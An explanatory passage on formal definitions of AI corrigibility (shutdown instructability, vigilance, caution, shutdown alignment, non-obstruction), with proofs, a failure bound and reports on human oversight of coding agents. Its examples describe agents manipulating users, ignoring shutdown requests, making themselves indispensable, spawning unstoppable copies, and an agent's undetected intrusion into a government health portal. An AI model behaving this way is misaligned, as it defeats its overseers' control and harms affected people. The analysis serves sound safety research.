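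In Carey and Everitt's terms, this assistant is disobedient, since it runs legacy code whatever the user wants. It has reason to disobey only because it cannot tell her about the code. If it could, she would approve the two matching combinations and refuse the others, for a payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait for her decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring to a rational human. The same holds if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows.

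Smaller improvements in what people know are less reliable and can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less often, and so can letting it send more kinds of message. In some games, adding one possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

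This does not contradict Carey and Everitt's point that a better-informed human can request shutdown less often. They consider a human facing a given policy, whereas Garber and colleagues let the assistant's policy change with what the human knows. If a company installs a better dashboard, its supervisors may therefore be able to judge the agent more accurately, but the agent may consult them less.

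Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff, so even a well-meaning assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed. All these results concern optimal play in a single round, with a rational or nearly rational human and no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in the real world.

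### How closely people watch their agents

Outside such models, supervision takes time. Following the International AI Safety Report, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes two ways people can lose control without any resistance from the system. They may come to trust an agent more than they should, or its decisions may become too numerous or complex to check. The agent could be perfectly obedient in both cases.

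Their own model treats human attention as something to ration. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the simulated human learned to oversee there. They avoided every safety violation, even though the human knew nothing about the task and only picked a safe move at random. A person might therefore need to pay attention only occasionally, if the agent flags the dangerous moments. But the human in this model cannot stop an agent that does not ask. The work also doesn't show how real people behave, since a language model played the human in the more realistic tests.

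Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on real users from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

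That is plausible, but an interruption rate cannot establish vigilance, because it does not show whether people interrupted when they needed to. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and customers may have reviewed the work in ways that Anthropic could not see. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Overman and Bayati have this kind of help in mind, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

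Measuring vigilance directly requires a situation in which someone clearly should object. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusing a command is less drastic than shutting the agent down, but it requires the same judgement. The testers could see the command, so those who did not refuse it failed through inattention.

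The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people with their own files at stake might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Even if the true rate is several times higher, it is still far below 100%.

The experiment also shows why P(C=0) is a poor measure of supervision unless it equals 1. If one command in a thousand were dangerous and people caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would be vigilant for 99.91% of commands, because the other 999 in every thousand need no objection. The share of necessary requests that people make is more informative.

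Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's commands. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that people who have to approve every few steps stop paying attention, but he notes that auto mode would still have let through the other 11%. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

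H can follow any rule, so one could treat the user and the classifier together as the source of H. The pair would come closer to vigilance than the user alone. But the user plays a smaller part, because Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic also supplies both the agent and the classifier, so part of the resulting control belongs to the developer.

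### An intrusion that nobody noticed

Sometimes nobody is watching the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The government's systems did not detect it. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

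According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the intrusion took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. An agent that stopped immediately when asked would have done the same damage, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion for about two months and so had no reason to ask.

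It is less clear whether OpenAI's staff failed to be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. If they had no information that distinguished this run from others, their vigilance depends on whether letting all such runs continue is better on average than stopping them. If it is, the staff were vigilant even though they did not know what the agent was doing. This can happen even if the agent hides nothing.

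The answer also depends on whose welfare U represents. The intrusion affected the Australian government, which could not ask the agent to stop because it did not know the agent was there. If U covers only OpenAI's interests, vigilance does not require anyone to request shutdown on Australia's behalf.

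## Caution, and what the three conditions guarantee together

An obedient agent with a vigilant supervisor can still do harm. Suppose the agent that looks after a company's servers gradually replaces the engineers' tools with ones that only it can use, and the company dismisses the engineers. The agent then starts to do the job badly, which gives the company a utility of −1 each night. Stopping the agent would bring the servers down, for a utility of −10, so the supervisor counts as vigilant even if she lets it run. The agent is also obedient, because it would stop if she asked.

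Carey and Everitt describe such an agent as avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. They close the loophole with a third condition. An agent is cautious if

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The server agent is not cautious, because the expected utility under a forced shutdown is −10. To be cautious, it would have had to keep the engineers' tools working, or at least make sure that someone else could take over. Caution therefore depends largely on what the agent does at D1, before anyone makes a request.

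The formal definition of vigilance compares carrying on with stopping, and leaves it to caution to ensure that stopping is acceptable. In their prose, Carey and Everitt describe a stronger condition, in which the human has to request shutdown whenever carrying on has a negative expected utility. A summary of their work in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) does the same. A supervisor who followed that rule would shut the server agent down and turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 10.

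### An average that depends on the zero point

Caution constrains only the average utility of a shutdown. If a shutdown reduces utility by 100 in 1% of cases and increases it by 2 in the rest, its expected utility is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = +0.98, so the agent is cautious. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent "can always be shut down without disutility", which is stronger than their formula requires. A stricter condition would require E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H] to be at least zero whatever the human knows. The agent in this example would fail that condition if the human could tell when one of the harmful cases had arisen.

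Caution is also the only one of the three conditions that depends on where the modeller sets the zero point of utility. Obedience does not involve utility, and vigilance compares two utilities, so adding the same amount to every outcome's utility changes neither. But if the company set zero at a night with its servers down, every utility would rise by 10, and the server agent would become both cautious and beneficial without behaving any differently.

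It makes sense, then, to fix the zero point before the agent can lower it. A natural choice is how well off the human would have been without the agent. An agent that runs a hospital ventilator can be cautious by this standard even though stopping the agent might kill the patient, because the patient would have been no better off if the agent had never existed. The same agent would not be cautious if zero were set at good health.

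Carey and Everitt suggest that developers could encourage caution by training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. Developers would not need to know exactly what the human values to do this. Such training might have stopped the server agent from scrapping the engineers' tools. It would probably do less to prevent a company from becoming dependent on an agent simply because the agent is good at its job.

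### Full and weak instructability

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. It is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the last two conditions but is obedient only on distribution, meaning it never disobeys a request that someone actually makes.

The chatbot that respects people and obeys them is fully instructable because it stops whenever they ask, they ask every time the conversation is bad for them, and stopping has a utility of exactly 0. The bot that manipulates people and inverts their requests is not even weakly instructable, because it disobeys requests that people actually make. The server agent that ignores its messages at night, when nobody sends any, is weakly but not fully instructable if running it at night is worthwhile and stopping it does no harm on average.

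An agent that shuts down as soon as it is switched on is also fully instructable, if shutting down is harmless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* calls agents that seek their own shutdown fairly safe but not very useful. That paper uses a looser definition of not resisting shutdown, which allows an agent to avoid shutdown for a while and improperly influence the decision to switch it off, as long as it eventually shuts down. It says that shutdown instructability rules out both behaviors.

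### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

The main result about the definition is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, so E[U] ≥ 0 (Proposition 6 of *Human Control*). Carey and Everitt prove this by considering what the human might know. An information state is a possible set of values for Pa^H, such as "the warning light is on". Let A be the set of information states that can arise and in which the agent's policy has a lower expected utility than a forced shutdown.

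1. Overall expected utility is the average over all information states, weighted by their probabilities. It splits into two sums, one for the states in A and one for the rest:

   E[U] = Σ_{pa in A} P(pa) E[U | pa] + Σ_{pa not in A} P(pa) E[U | pa].

2. Outside A, the policy does at least as well as a forced shutdown, by the definition of A. Replacing E[U | pa] with E[U_{S=0} | pa] in the second sum therefore leaves it the same or lowers it.

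3. In A, a shutdown is needed, so a vigilant human requests one with probability one.

4. Obedience ensures that the agent stops for any imposed request, and a request that the human makes freely has the same effect as an imposed one. So the agent always stops in A. Forcing a shutdown would then change nothing, and E[U | pa] equals E[U_{S=0} | pa].

5. Every term now refers to a forced shutdown, and the terms add up to E[U_{S=0}]. The probabilities P(pa) are still the right weights because the human's information comes before the shutdown, so forcing one cannot alter it. Hence E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

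6. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Steps 1 to 5 use only obedience and vigilance. They still apply to the indispensable server agent, but they establish only that −1 is at least −10.

As with the supervisor who never misses a warning, stopping in A makes the policy equal to a forced shutdown there, so A must be empty and the first sum is zero. So in every information state, not just on average, the human does at least as well as under a forced shutdown. With the stricter version of caution, the policy would also be beneficial in every information state.

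The proof also works for weak instructability, although Carey and Everitt state the proposition only for the full version. Step 4 involves only requests the human actually makes, and obedience on distribution covers those. Full obedience doesn't increase expected utility in the current setup, but it protects people who start making requests in new situations.

The proof does not assume that the agent maximises anything or that the human is rational. It also gives no method for meeting the three conditions. In his thesis, Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

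### Leaving out one condition

Two of the chatbot's existing policies and a slight change to the model are enough to show why Proposition 6 needs all three conditions.

| Missing condition | What the bot does | Expected utility under forced shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Respects people and obeys | 0 | +1/2 |
| Obedience | Respects people but does the opposite of what they ask | 0 | −1/2 |
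| Vigilance | Manipulates people and obeys | 0 | −1/2 |
| Caution | Deletes every user's notes, then respects them and obeys | −1 | −1/2 |

Without obedience, people ask the bot to stop exactly when they should, but it keeps talking to those who ask and stops talking to those it could help.

In the original model, the user's utility is always 0 if the bot stops, so the bot is always cautious. The last row therefore adds an earlier act, deleting the user's notes, which lowers each user's utility by 1 whether or not the conversation continues. Half of the users then stop the bot and end up with −1, while the other half gain 1 from the conversation and end up with 0.

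Stopping this last bot would leave nobody worse off than they already are, so it has not made itself indispensable. It has done its damage before anyone has had a chance to object. Caution thus rules out this second kind of harm, which obedience and vigilance cannot prevent.

The three conditions are sufficient for a benefit but not necessary. The bot that manipulates and inverts produces the same benefit of +1/2 as the respectful bot, even though it disobeys everyone.

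### When control is imperfect

No real agent is likely to meet the conditions with certainty, so it is worth asking how much of the guarantee survives a few failures. Carey and Everitt do not calculate this, but a small change to their proof gives an answer. Let

- δ be the probability that the human fails to make a request that is needed, P(C=1);
- η be the probability that the human makes a request and the agent does not stop, P(H=0 and S≠0);
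- ℓ be the largest loss, compared with a forced shutdown, that the human could suffer because the agent did not stop.

Then

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − (δ + η)ℓ.

The bound follows from comparing the agent's policy with a forced shutdown in each information state. Outside A, the policy does at least as well on average. In A, there is no loss when the agent stops. If it continues, either the human failed to ask it to stop, which has probability δ, or the human asked and the agent carried on, which has probability at most η. The loss is at most ℓ in either case, so the total expected loss is at most (δ + η)ℓ. If δ and η are both zero, the right-hand side is just E[U_{S=0}], and caution gives Proposition 6 again.

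For example, suppose the agent obeys every request (η = 0), the human misses a needed request 1% of the time (δ = 0.01), and the largest loss is 1,000. The policy can then be worse than a forced shutdown by up to 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If a forced shutdown is worth 0, the human's expected utility could be as low as −10 even though the agent is cautious. A benefit is guaranteed only if a forced shutdown would leave the human better off by at least 10.

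The true figure is often much better than the bound, because the bound leaves out any good the agent does. The tired supervisor from the software update example misses a needed request on one night in a hundred, and a faulty update costs her company 5. The bound guarantees only −0.05 a night, but sound updates bring in 0.9 a night on average, so the company actually averages +0.85. The bound is exact only when every lapse causes the full loss ℓ and the agent achieves nothing on nights when it does no harm.

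A test of obedience measures how often the agent ignores a request, but η also depends on how often people make one, so the test result can't be put into the formula directly. If an agent ignores 2% of requests and its users make a request in 5% of sessions, η is 0.1%. This estimate assumes that the agent treats real requests like test requests, and it would be too optimistic if the agent were most reluctant to stop when the stakes were highest.

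δ depends on how often shutdown is needed. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and users miss the same share of those as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, δ is about 0.09%. With ℓ at 1,000, the possible loss is about 0.86 per command, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day.

The bound multiplies the failure rates by ℓ, so limiting the damage an agent can do helps as much as making failures rarer. Restricting its permissions so that ℓ falls from 1,000 to 100 improves the bound as much as cutting both δ and η tenfold, and is probably easier to verify.

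A causal diagram alone cannot supply these numbers. In discussing the limits of his thesis, Carey notes that a diagram can show whether one variable affects another but not how strongly, and that control often depends on that strength.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result for one agent design, which keeps safety goals separate from the task reward and gives the safety goals priority. If the agent learns each part with a small enough error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates a safety criterion is bounded and the human still benefits overall. The result also covers agents that create other agents over many steps. But it applies only to that design, whereas one can calculate (δ + η)ℓ for any agent without knowing how it works inside.

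### Comparison with the older criteria of corrigibility

Carey and Everitt wanted a definition strong enough to support proofs but still close to the four criteria of Soares and colleagues. Their definition matches those criteria well for shutdown itself and less well elsewhere.

Soares and colleagues want the system to tolerate or help with attempts to turn it off, which corresponds to obedience. Obedience requires more than tolerance, since the shutdown has to succeed and the agent may need to help bring it about. But they also want programmers to be able to *alter* the system. An agent that stopped on request but scrambled its own code to prevent later changes could still be shutdown instructable, if stopping it did no harm on average.

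Obedience also covers repairs to the off switch, and the newer definition is again stricter here. Soares and colleagues would accept an agent that merely reported a broken switch, but obedience requires a switch that works. The newer definition is more lenient about other safety measures, as the disconnected warning light showed.

S=0 requires only that subagents stop, whereas Soares and colleagues require that any agent the system creates also be corrigible. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise has separate requirements that an agent not build subagents that nobody can shut down, and that its successors shut down on request as it does. Under shutdown instructability, a subagent could mislead people as long as it stopped with its parent and didn't keep anyone from requesting a shutdown when one was needed.

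Soares and colleagues also want the agent to preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes, while a single shutdown problem covers only one request. An agent could satisfy all three conditions today and tomorrow start a copy of itself that nobody can stop. To rule this out, the agent would have to meet the conditions at every step where someone might want to stop it.

The remaining criterion, that the agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, fits least well because it concerns what the agent is trying to do, whereas Carey and Everitt consider only its behaviour and the consequences. A lie that fools nobody breaks the older criterion but has no effect on vigilance. An agent could also violate vigilance without attempting anything improper, if its honest reassurance made its supervisor complacent and she failed to make a request she should have made.

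Carey and Everitt argue that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on intentions. This is clearly true of obedience, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility, so testing them requires knowing what is good for the human as well as what the agent does.

### Manipulation that the definition permits

An agent can be shutdown instructable and still influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown. *Human Control* gives the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. According to Carey and Everitt, an agent that manipulates people this way must also do enough good to make letting it continue worthwhile, because otherwise a vigilant human would request shutdown.

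The timing of the good and the harm also matters. Suppose the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 30 worth of harm. If the agent has to keep running to finish the cure, carrying on is worth 70 and stopping is worth 0, so a vigilant person can let it continue. But suppose the cure is already complete, and the harm from the extra computing power will come only if the agent carries on. Stopping is then worth 100 and carrying on 70, so a vigilant person who knows this has to request shutdown. A vigilant person can therefore let a manipulative agent continue if the benefit still depends on its running, or if it is too late for a shutdown to undo the harm.

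The three conditions also allow an agent to manipulate people into asking for shutdown. A human who makes needless requests is still vigilant, so an agent could frighten its users into switching it off every day and meet all three conditions, as long as stopping was harmless. Other definitions forbid this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown, and in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an agent should try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the button. Thorstad drops the second half of Thornley's requirement because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage a shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. That seems reasonable if the agent gives an honest warning, but it does not justify allowing an agent to lie.

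Similar gaps exist in other formal accounts. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes an agent that provably satisfies six requirements for corrigibility, but acknowledges that such an agent may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". It seems hard to forbid all undue influence without first defining it. Shutdown instructability avoids the need for that definition by considering only whether people ask for shutdown when they need to.

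### Harm outside the guarantee

Proposition 6 concerns the utility of one human, or of whomever U represents. If U represents only an agent's owner, and the agent earns the owner 10 by taking 50 from strangers, the owner has no reason to stop it and the policy counts as beneficial. One could define U to include the strangers, but then the owner would have to request shutdown on the strangers' behalf to count as vigilant. An owner who didn't know or care about the theft wouldn't do this, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

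The definition also does not prevent people from using an agent for harmful purposes. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make unreasonable or harmful requests, and that designers must then limit the users' control. For most requests, these limits do not conflict with instructability, because obedience concerns only requests to stop, so an agent can refuse to help with a fraud and still be instructable.

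Harmful requests to stop are harder to handle. If a careless nurse tries to switch off a system that is keeping patients alive, a designer may want the system to refuse, but a system that ever refuses is not obedient. The designer could instead let the nurse stop it and make stopping safe, for instance by having other equipment take over. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by some democratic process may be better than control by individual users, though a group can also make inappropriate requests. They add that people who can control an AI system are easier to hold legally and morally responsible for what it does.

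Finally, good outcomes can offset bad ones in the average. Suppose an agent's medical advice has a value of −90 for one patient in a hundred and +1 for each of the others, while stopping the agent has a value of 0. The average is 0.99 − 0.90 = +0.09. If the doctor in charge cannot tell which patients are at risk, she is vigilant even if she never stops the agent. If a blood test identified them, she would have to stop the agent for those patients to remain vigilant, and the average would rise to +0.99. Vigilance therefore prevents offsetting only between patients whom the doctor can tell apart.

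Caution allows good cases to offset bad ones even when people can tell them apart. One example is the agent whose shutdown causes a loss of 100 in 1% of cases and a gain of 2 in the rest. Someone who knows she is in one of the bad cases may have to choose between losing 100 by stopping the agent and losing 99 by letting it continue. She can let it continue and still be vigilant, and the agent meets all three conditions because other cases turn out well.

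## How instructability relates to shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

An instructable agent needs a person to keep watching and request a shutdown at the right moments. This takes time, and people often do it badly, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests. In some settings nobody can watch. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, shutdown alignment, which an agent has if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. They connect it with proposals for "fiduciary" AI, which would act on its overseer's values without waiting for instructions.

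Carey and Everitt give two reasons to want obedience even if one could build such an agent. An agent that is unsure what its overseer wants may have to listen to requests in order to stay aligned. People also change their minds, and an agent that was right about their old values can then get in their way.

### Shutting down without a request

A policy is shutdown aligned if, in every information state that can arise,

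E[U | Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H] implies P(S=0 | Pa^H) = 1.

The left half of the formula for shutdown alignment is the same as in the definition of vigilance, but the right half requires the agent to shut down rather than the human to request it. The formula doesn't include the request, so an aligned agent may ignore it. An aligned agent may also shut down more often than necessary, just as a vigilant human may make unnecessary requests.

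In the update agent example, a sound update is worth 1 to the company and a faulty one is worth −5, and a warning light marks the one in ten that are faulty. If the agent can see the light and shuts down for the night whenever it is on, the agent is aligned, and the company averages 0.9 a night even if the supervisor sometimes misses a warning. If the agent were obedient but could not see the light, the company would lose 5 each time the supervisor missed a warning.

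Both of the chatbot's best policies are aligned. The bot that respects people and obeys them stops whenever the conversation is bad for them, because they ask it to. The bot that manipulates people and inverts their requests also stops in exactly those cases, because it can still work out their values from the requests it has distorted.

### Doing at least as well as a shutdown

The condition looks like a rule about when to stop, but it is equivalent to something simpler. As with instructable policies, an agent that is certain to stop in some information state does exactly as well there as under a forced shutdown, which makes the left half of the condition false. An agent can therefore satisfy the condition only if there is no state in which the left half is true. So a policy is shutdown aligned exactly when

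E[U | Pa^H] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H]

in every information state that the human can reach. In other words, whatever the human might know, the agent does at least as well on average as a forced shutdown.

An agent can be shutdown aligned without ever shutting down. For example, the update agent that doesn't share its test results is shutdown aligned because its expected value is +0.4 a night, given what its supervisor knows.

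So the standard depends on what the human knows, even though the agent doesn't have to listen to the human. If a supervisor is watching a working light, the agent that installs everything is not aligned, because it scores −5 on warning nights. But if the company sends the supervisor home, no request depends on the light, so the light is no longer part of Pa^H. The only average left to check is +0.4, so the same agent counts as aligned.

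This is awkward because Carey and Everitt introduced shutdown alignment for cases where constant supervision is impractical, and it requires the least in those cases. The modeller could instead use the information an attentive supervisor would have, but would then have to decide what an absent person would have noticed.

### What alignment guarantees

Any policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial (Proposition 8 of *Human Control*). In each information state, an aligned policy does at least as well as a forced shutdown. Averaging over these states gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least zero. The result fails without caution. For example, the indispensable server agent is aligned, because letting it run is worth −1 and stopping it is worth −10, but it still harms the company.

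Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9). When a shutdown is needed, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent carries it out. This argument relies only on requests that people actually make, so weakly instructable policies are aligned too. The converse is false, because the bot that manipulates and inverts is aligned but disobedient.

It also follows that every aligned policy ensures vigilance, though Carey and Everitt do not draw this conclusion. Under an aligned policy, continuing is never worse than stopping, given what the human knows, so there is no needed shutdown request that the human could fail to make. Of the three conditions, a cautious, aligned agent can therefore lack only obedience. If it is obedient, it is shutdown instructable, and if it is obedient on distribution, it is weakly instructable.

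### When alignment requires an agent to listen

Theorem 10 describes circumstances in which an aligned agent has to follow the requests it receives. According to Carey and Everitt, an aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four assumptions:

1. The agent does not shut down indiscriminately, meaning in every case.
2. Its decision at D2 determines whether it shuts down.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values. If the human requests a shutdown, or is not vigilant, it is possible that shutting down is the better option.
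4. It is cautious.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Suppose only the supervisor can see the warning light, and she requests a shutdown exactly when it is on. If the agent installs updates regardless of her requests, it will sometimes install one when the light is on, and then it is not aligned. It could stay aligned by shutting down every night, but the company would never get an update. To be aligned and still install some updates, the agent has to shut down when she asks.

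This applies even if most requests are mistaken. Suppose that nine in ten of the people who ask the chatbot to stop would get +1 if it continued, and the remaining tenth would get −1. If the bot ignored all of these requests, the average outcome would be 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, compared with 0 if it stopped. But the people in the remaining tenth are in a different information state from the others, because their requests depend on their values, and an aligned bot must do at least as well as shutdown in every state. Since the bot cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to stop for both.

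By contrast, an agent that can see the warning light can tell that the update is sound when the light is off. If the supervisor asks it to stop on such a night, it can ignore her and still be aligned.

The theorem guarantees only weak instructability because alignment concerns what happens under the human's current behaviour. Alignment does not require the agent to stop in response to requests the human does not make.

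### Repairing the uncertainty assumption

The formal version of the third assumption is stricter than the description in words. Let Pa^{D2} be what the agent observes when it makes its second decision. As printed, the assumption is that

P(C=1 or H=0) > 0 and P(pa^{D2}) > 0

together imply

P(E[U | Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H] given pa^{D2}) > 0.

If there is any chance that the human requests a shutdown or is not vigilant, then every situation in which the agent decides must be one where a shutdown might be needed.

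Even the chatbot that respects people and obeys them fails this test. Half of its users ask it to stop, so the first line is true. The second line is false because the bot stops for those users and benefits the rest, which leaves nobody worse off than under a forced shutdown. No aligned policy is worse than a shutdown in any information state that can arise, so an aligned policy can meet the printed assumption only if the human never requests a shutdown. The theorem is still true, but only trivially, because an agent that never receives a request cannot disobey one.

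Carey repeats the assumption and the proof unchanged in his thesis a year later. The proof also uses a symbol for an altered version of the request, but neither work defines the symbol. It seems to stand for what a vigilant human would have requested.

Two changes bring the assumption closer to the description in words. The first is to apply it separately to each situation in which the agent decides, so that a request in one situation implies nothing about the others. The second is to call a shutdown needed when *running* would be worse than stopping given the human's information, whatever the agent actually does. With both changes, the assumption is that wherever the human may have requested a shutdown, running may be worse than stopping.

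The respectful chatbot meets this version of the assumption. When it receives a request to stop, the conversation is bad for the person, so continuing would be worse than stopping. When the person wants to continue, there is no request and no lapse, so the assumption requires nothing. The bot that manipulates and inverts does not meet the assumption, because when someone asks it to stop, the bot has information showing that they would benefit from continuing. The assumption should exclude this bot, since it is aligned but ignores requests.

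The repaired theorem also needs the assumption that the agent has no relevant information that the human lacks. Suppose the warning light gives false alarms, so that only half of the updates it flags are faulty. On a warning night, the supervisor expects running to be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so she always requests a shutdown. The agent has a perfect test and installs only the sound updates, regardless of what she asks. It is aligned because it averages +0.5 on warning nights, which is better than stopping, but it ignores half of her requests.

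With this extra assumption, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose an aligned agent sometimes keeps running after a real shutdown request. By the uncertainty assumption, it sometimes does so in an information state where running is worse than stopping. It has no information that would help it choose better moments to run within that state, so it does worse on average there than under a forced shutdown, which contradicts alignment. The agent must therefore obey every request that actually occurs, and since it is also cautious and ensures vigilance, it is weakly instructable. The assumption that the agent does not always shut down is unnecessary, because an agent that always shuts down never disobeys.

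The extra assumption resembles the condition in Garber and colleagues' result that an assistant loses nothing by deferring to a rational human if its own observations add nothing to what the human knows. The assumption also limits the theorem's use, because people will often want an AI system that knows things they do not, and such an agent can be aligned while overruling them.

### Asking what happens if people change their minds

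In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed that people want corrigible AI systems because they want non-obstruction, meaning that a system won't get in their way, whatever their goals turn out to be. In a comment on Turner's post, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt test both ideas formally, starting from the question of whether the agent would still obey if the human changed their mind.

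In the paper, a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. This is weaker than alignment because it concerns only the overall average. Two new rules represent a change of mind. The rule g^U replaces the human's utility function, and g^H replaces the rule for the human's requests. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot may stop asking it to leave. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them.

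The agent's policy stays the same throughout, but its behavior can change, because a policy can respond to requests and the requests may change. An agent that ignores requests, however, may have no way of finding out that the human now wants something else.

Turner's original version of non-obstruction compares switching the AI on with leaving it off, whereas Carey and Everitt compare letting it run with forcing a shutdown after it has already acted. The indispensable server agent is obstructive by Turner's standard because the company would have been better off without it. But once the engineers have gone, running the agent is better than stopping it, so it weakly outperforms shutdown. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that non-obstruction in their sense lets an agent avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

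### Changes that keep the human vigilant

No agent that relies on requests can cope with every change. Suppose the people who used to benefit from the chatbot now suffer from it, and vice versa, but everyone makes the same requests as before. The respectful bot then stops for those it could help and continues with those it harms, so its expected utility falls from +1/2 to −1/2. It seems unfair to blame the bot, since people are now asking for the wrong thing and the bot did nothing to cause that.

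Carey and Everitt therefore consider only vigilance-preserving changes, after which the human is still vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. More precisely, for every setting of the random factors in the model, if C was 0 before the change, it must be 0 afterwards. The example above breaks this rule because the people the bot now harms do not ask it to stop. If they did, and the people who now benefit asked it to continue, the change would preserve vigilance and the respectful bot would again average +1/2.

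Theorem 14 says which policies are non-obstructive for every change of this kind: those that combine obedience with ensured vigilance, and no others.

One direction follows from the proof that instructable policies are beneficial. Suppose an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, and the human then changes but remains vigilant.

1. The human was vigilant in every case that could arise, so they still are.
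2. The agent is still obedient. The test of obedience imposes a request from outside, so it does not matter how the human now decides what to request. The new utility function makes no difference either, because utility comes after shutdown in the causal order.
3. Obedience and vigilance are enough to show that E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], as in the first five steps of the earlier proof. This is what it means to weakly outperform shutdown.

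Obedience on distribution would not be enough here, because a change of mind can lead people to make requests in new situations.

### A penalty that exposes any lapse

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the two properties and construct a change that makes the policy obstructive.

If the policy does not ensure vigilance, they leave the human's behaviour unchanged and change only the utility function. Let A again be the set of information states in which a shutdown is needed. The new utility is −α whenever the agent keeps running in a state in A, where −α is lower than any utility in the original model. Otherwise, the utility stays the same.

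This change leaves the human vigilant in exactly the same cases as before. In the states in A, a shutdown is still needed, because running has become worse and the value of a forced shutdown is the same. Outside A, nothing has changed. But because there was a lapse, the agent sometimes keeps running in A, and the human now loses α each time it does. A large enough α pushes the policy's expected utility below that of a forced shutdown, which α does not affect.

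The tired supervisor misses one warning in ten. Before the change, the good nights made up for her lapses. With any α above 90, the penalty is large enough that they no longer do, although she is as attentive as before.

If the policy ensures vigilance but is disobedient, the change affects behaviour as well. Carey and Everitt find a situation in which the agent would not stop, like the server agent that ignores its messages at night. They have the human request a shutdown in that situation, then attach a penalty of α to every ignored request.

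Strictly, the penalty should apply only in the chosen situation. Suppose that in another situation the human tosses a coin to decide whether to request shutdown, and the agent ignores any request. If every ignored request carried a large penalty, shutdown would become necessary in that situation, and each toss that led to no request would be a new lapse in vigilance. The theorem still holds if the penalty is limited to the chosen situation, because the human always requests shutdown there and nothing changes elsewhere.

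Carey and Everitt conclude that the theorem partly confirms Dennis's conjecture and justifies their strict definition, since any lapse or disobedience harms the human in some possible world. The argument is valid, but those worlds can be extreme. The human may lose an unlimited amount from one ignored request, or may care about being obeyed for its own sake. Someone who wanted non-obstruction only for goals people are likely to have, with limited losses, could accept an imperfect agent.

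### An aligned agent that gets in the way

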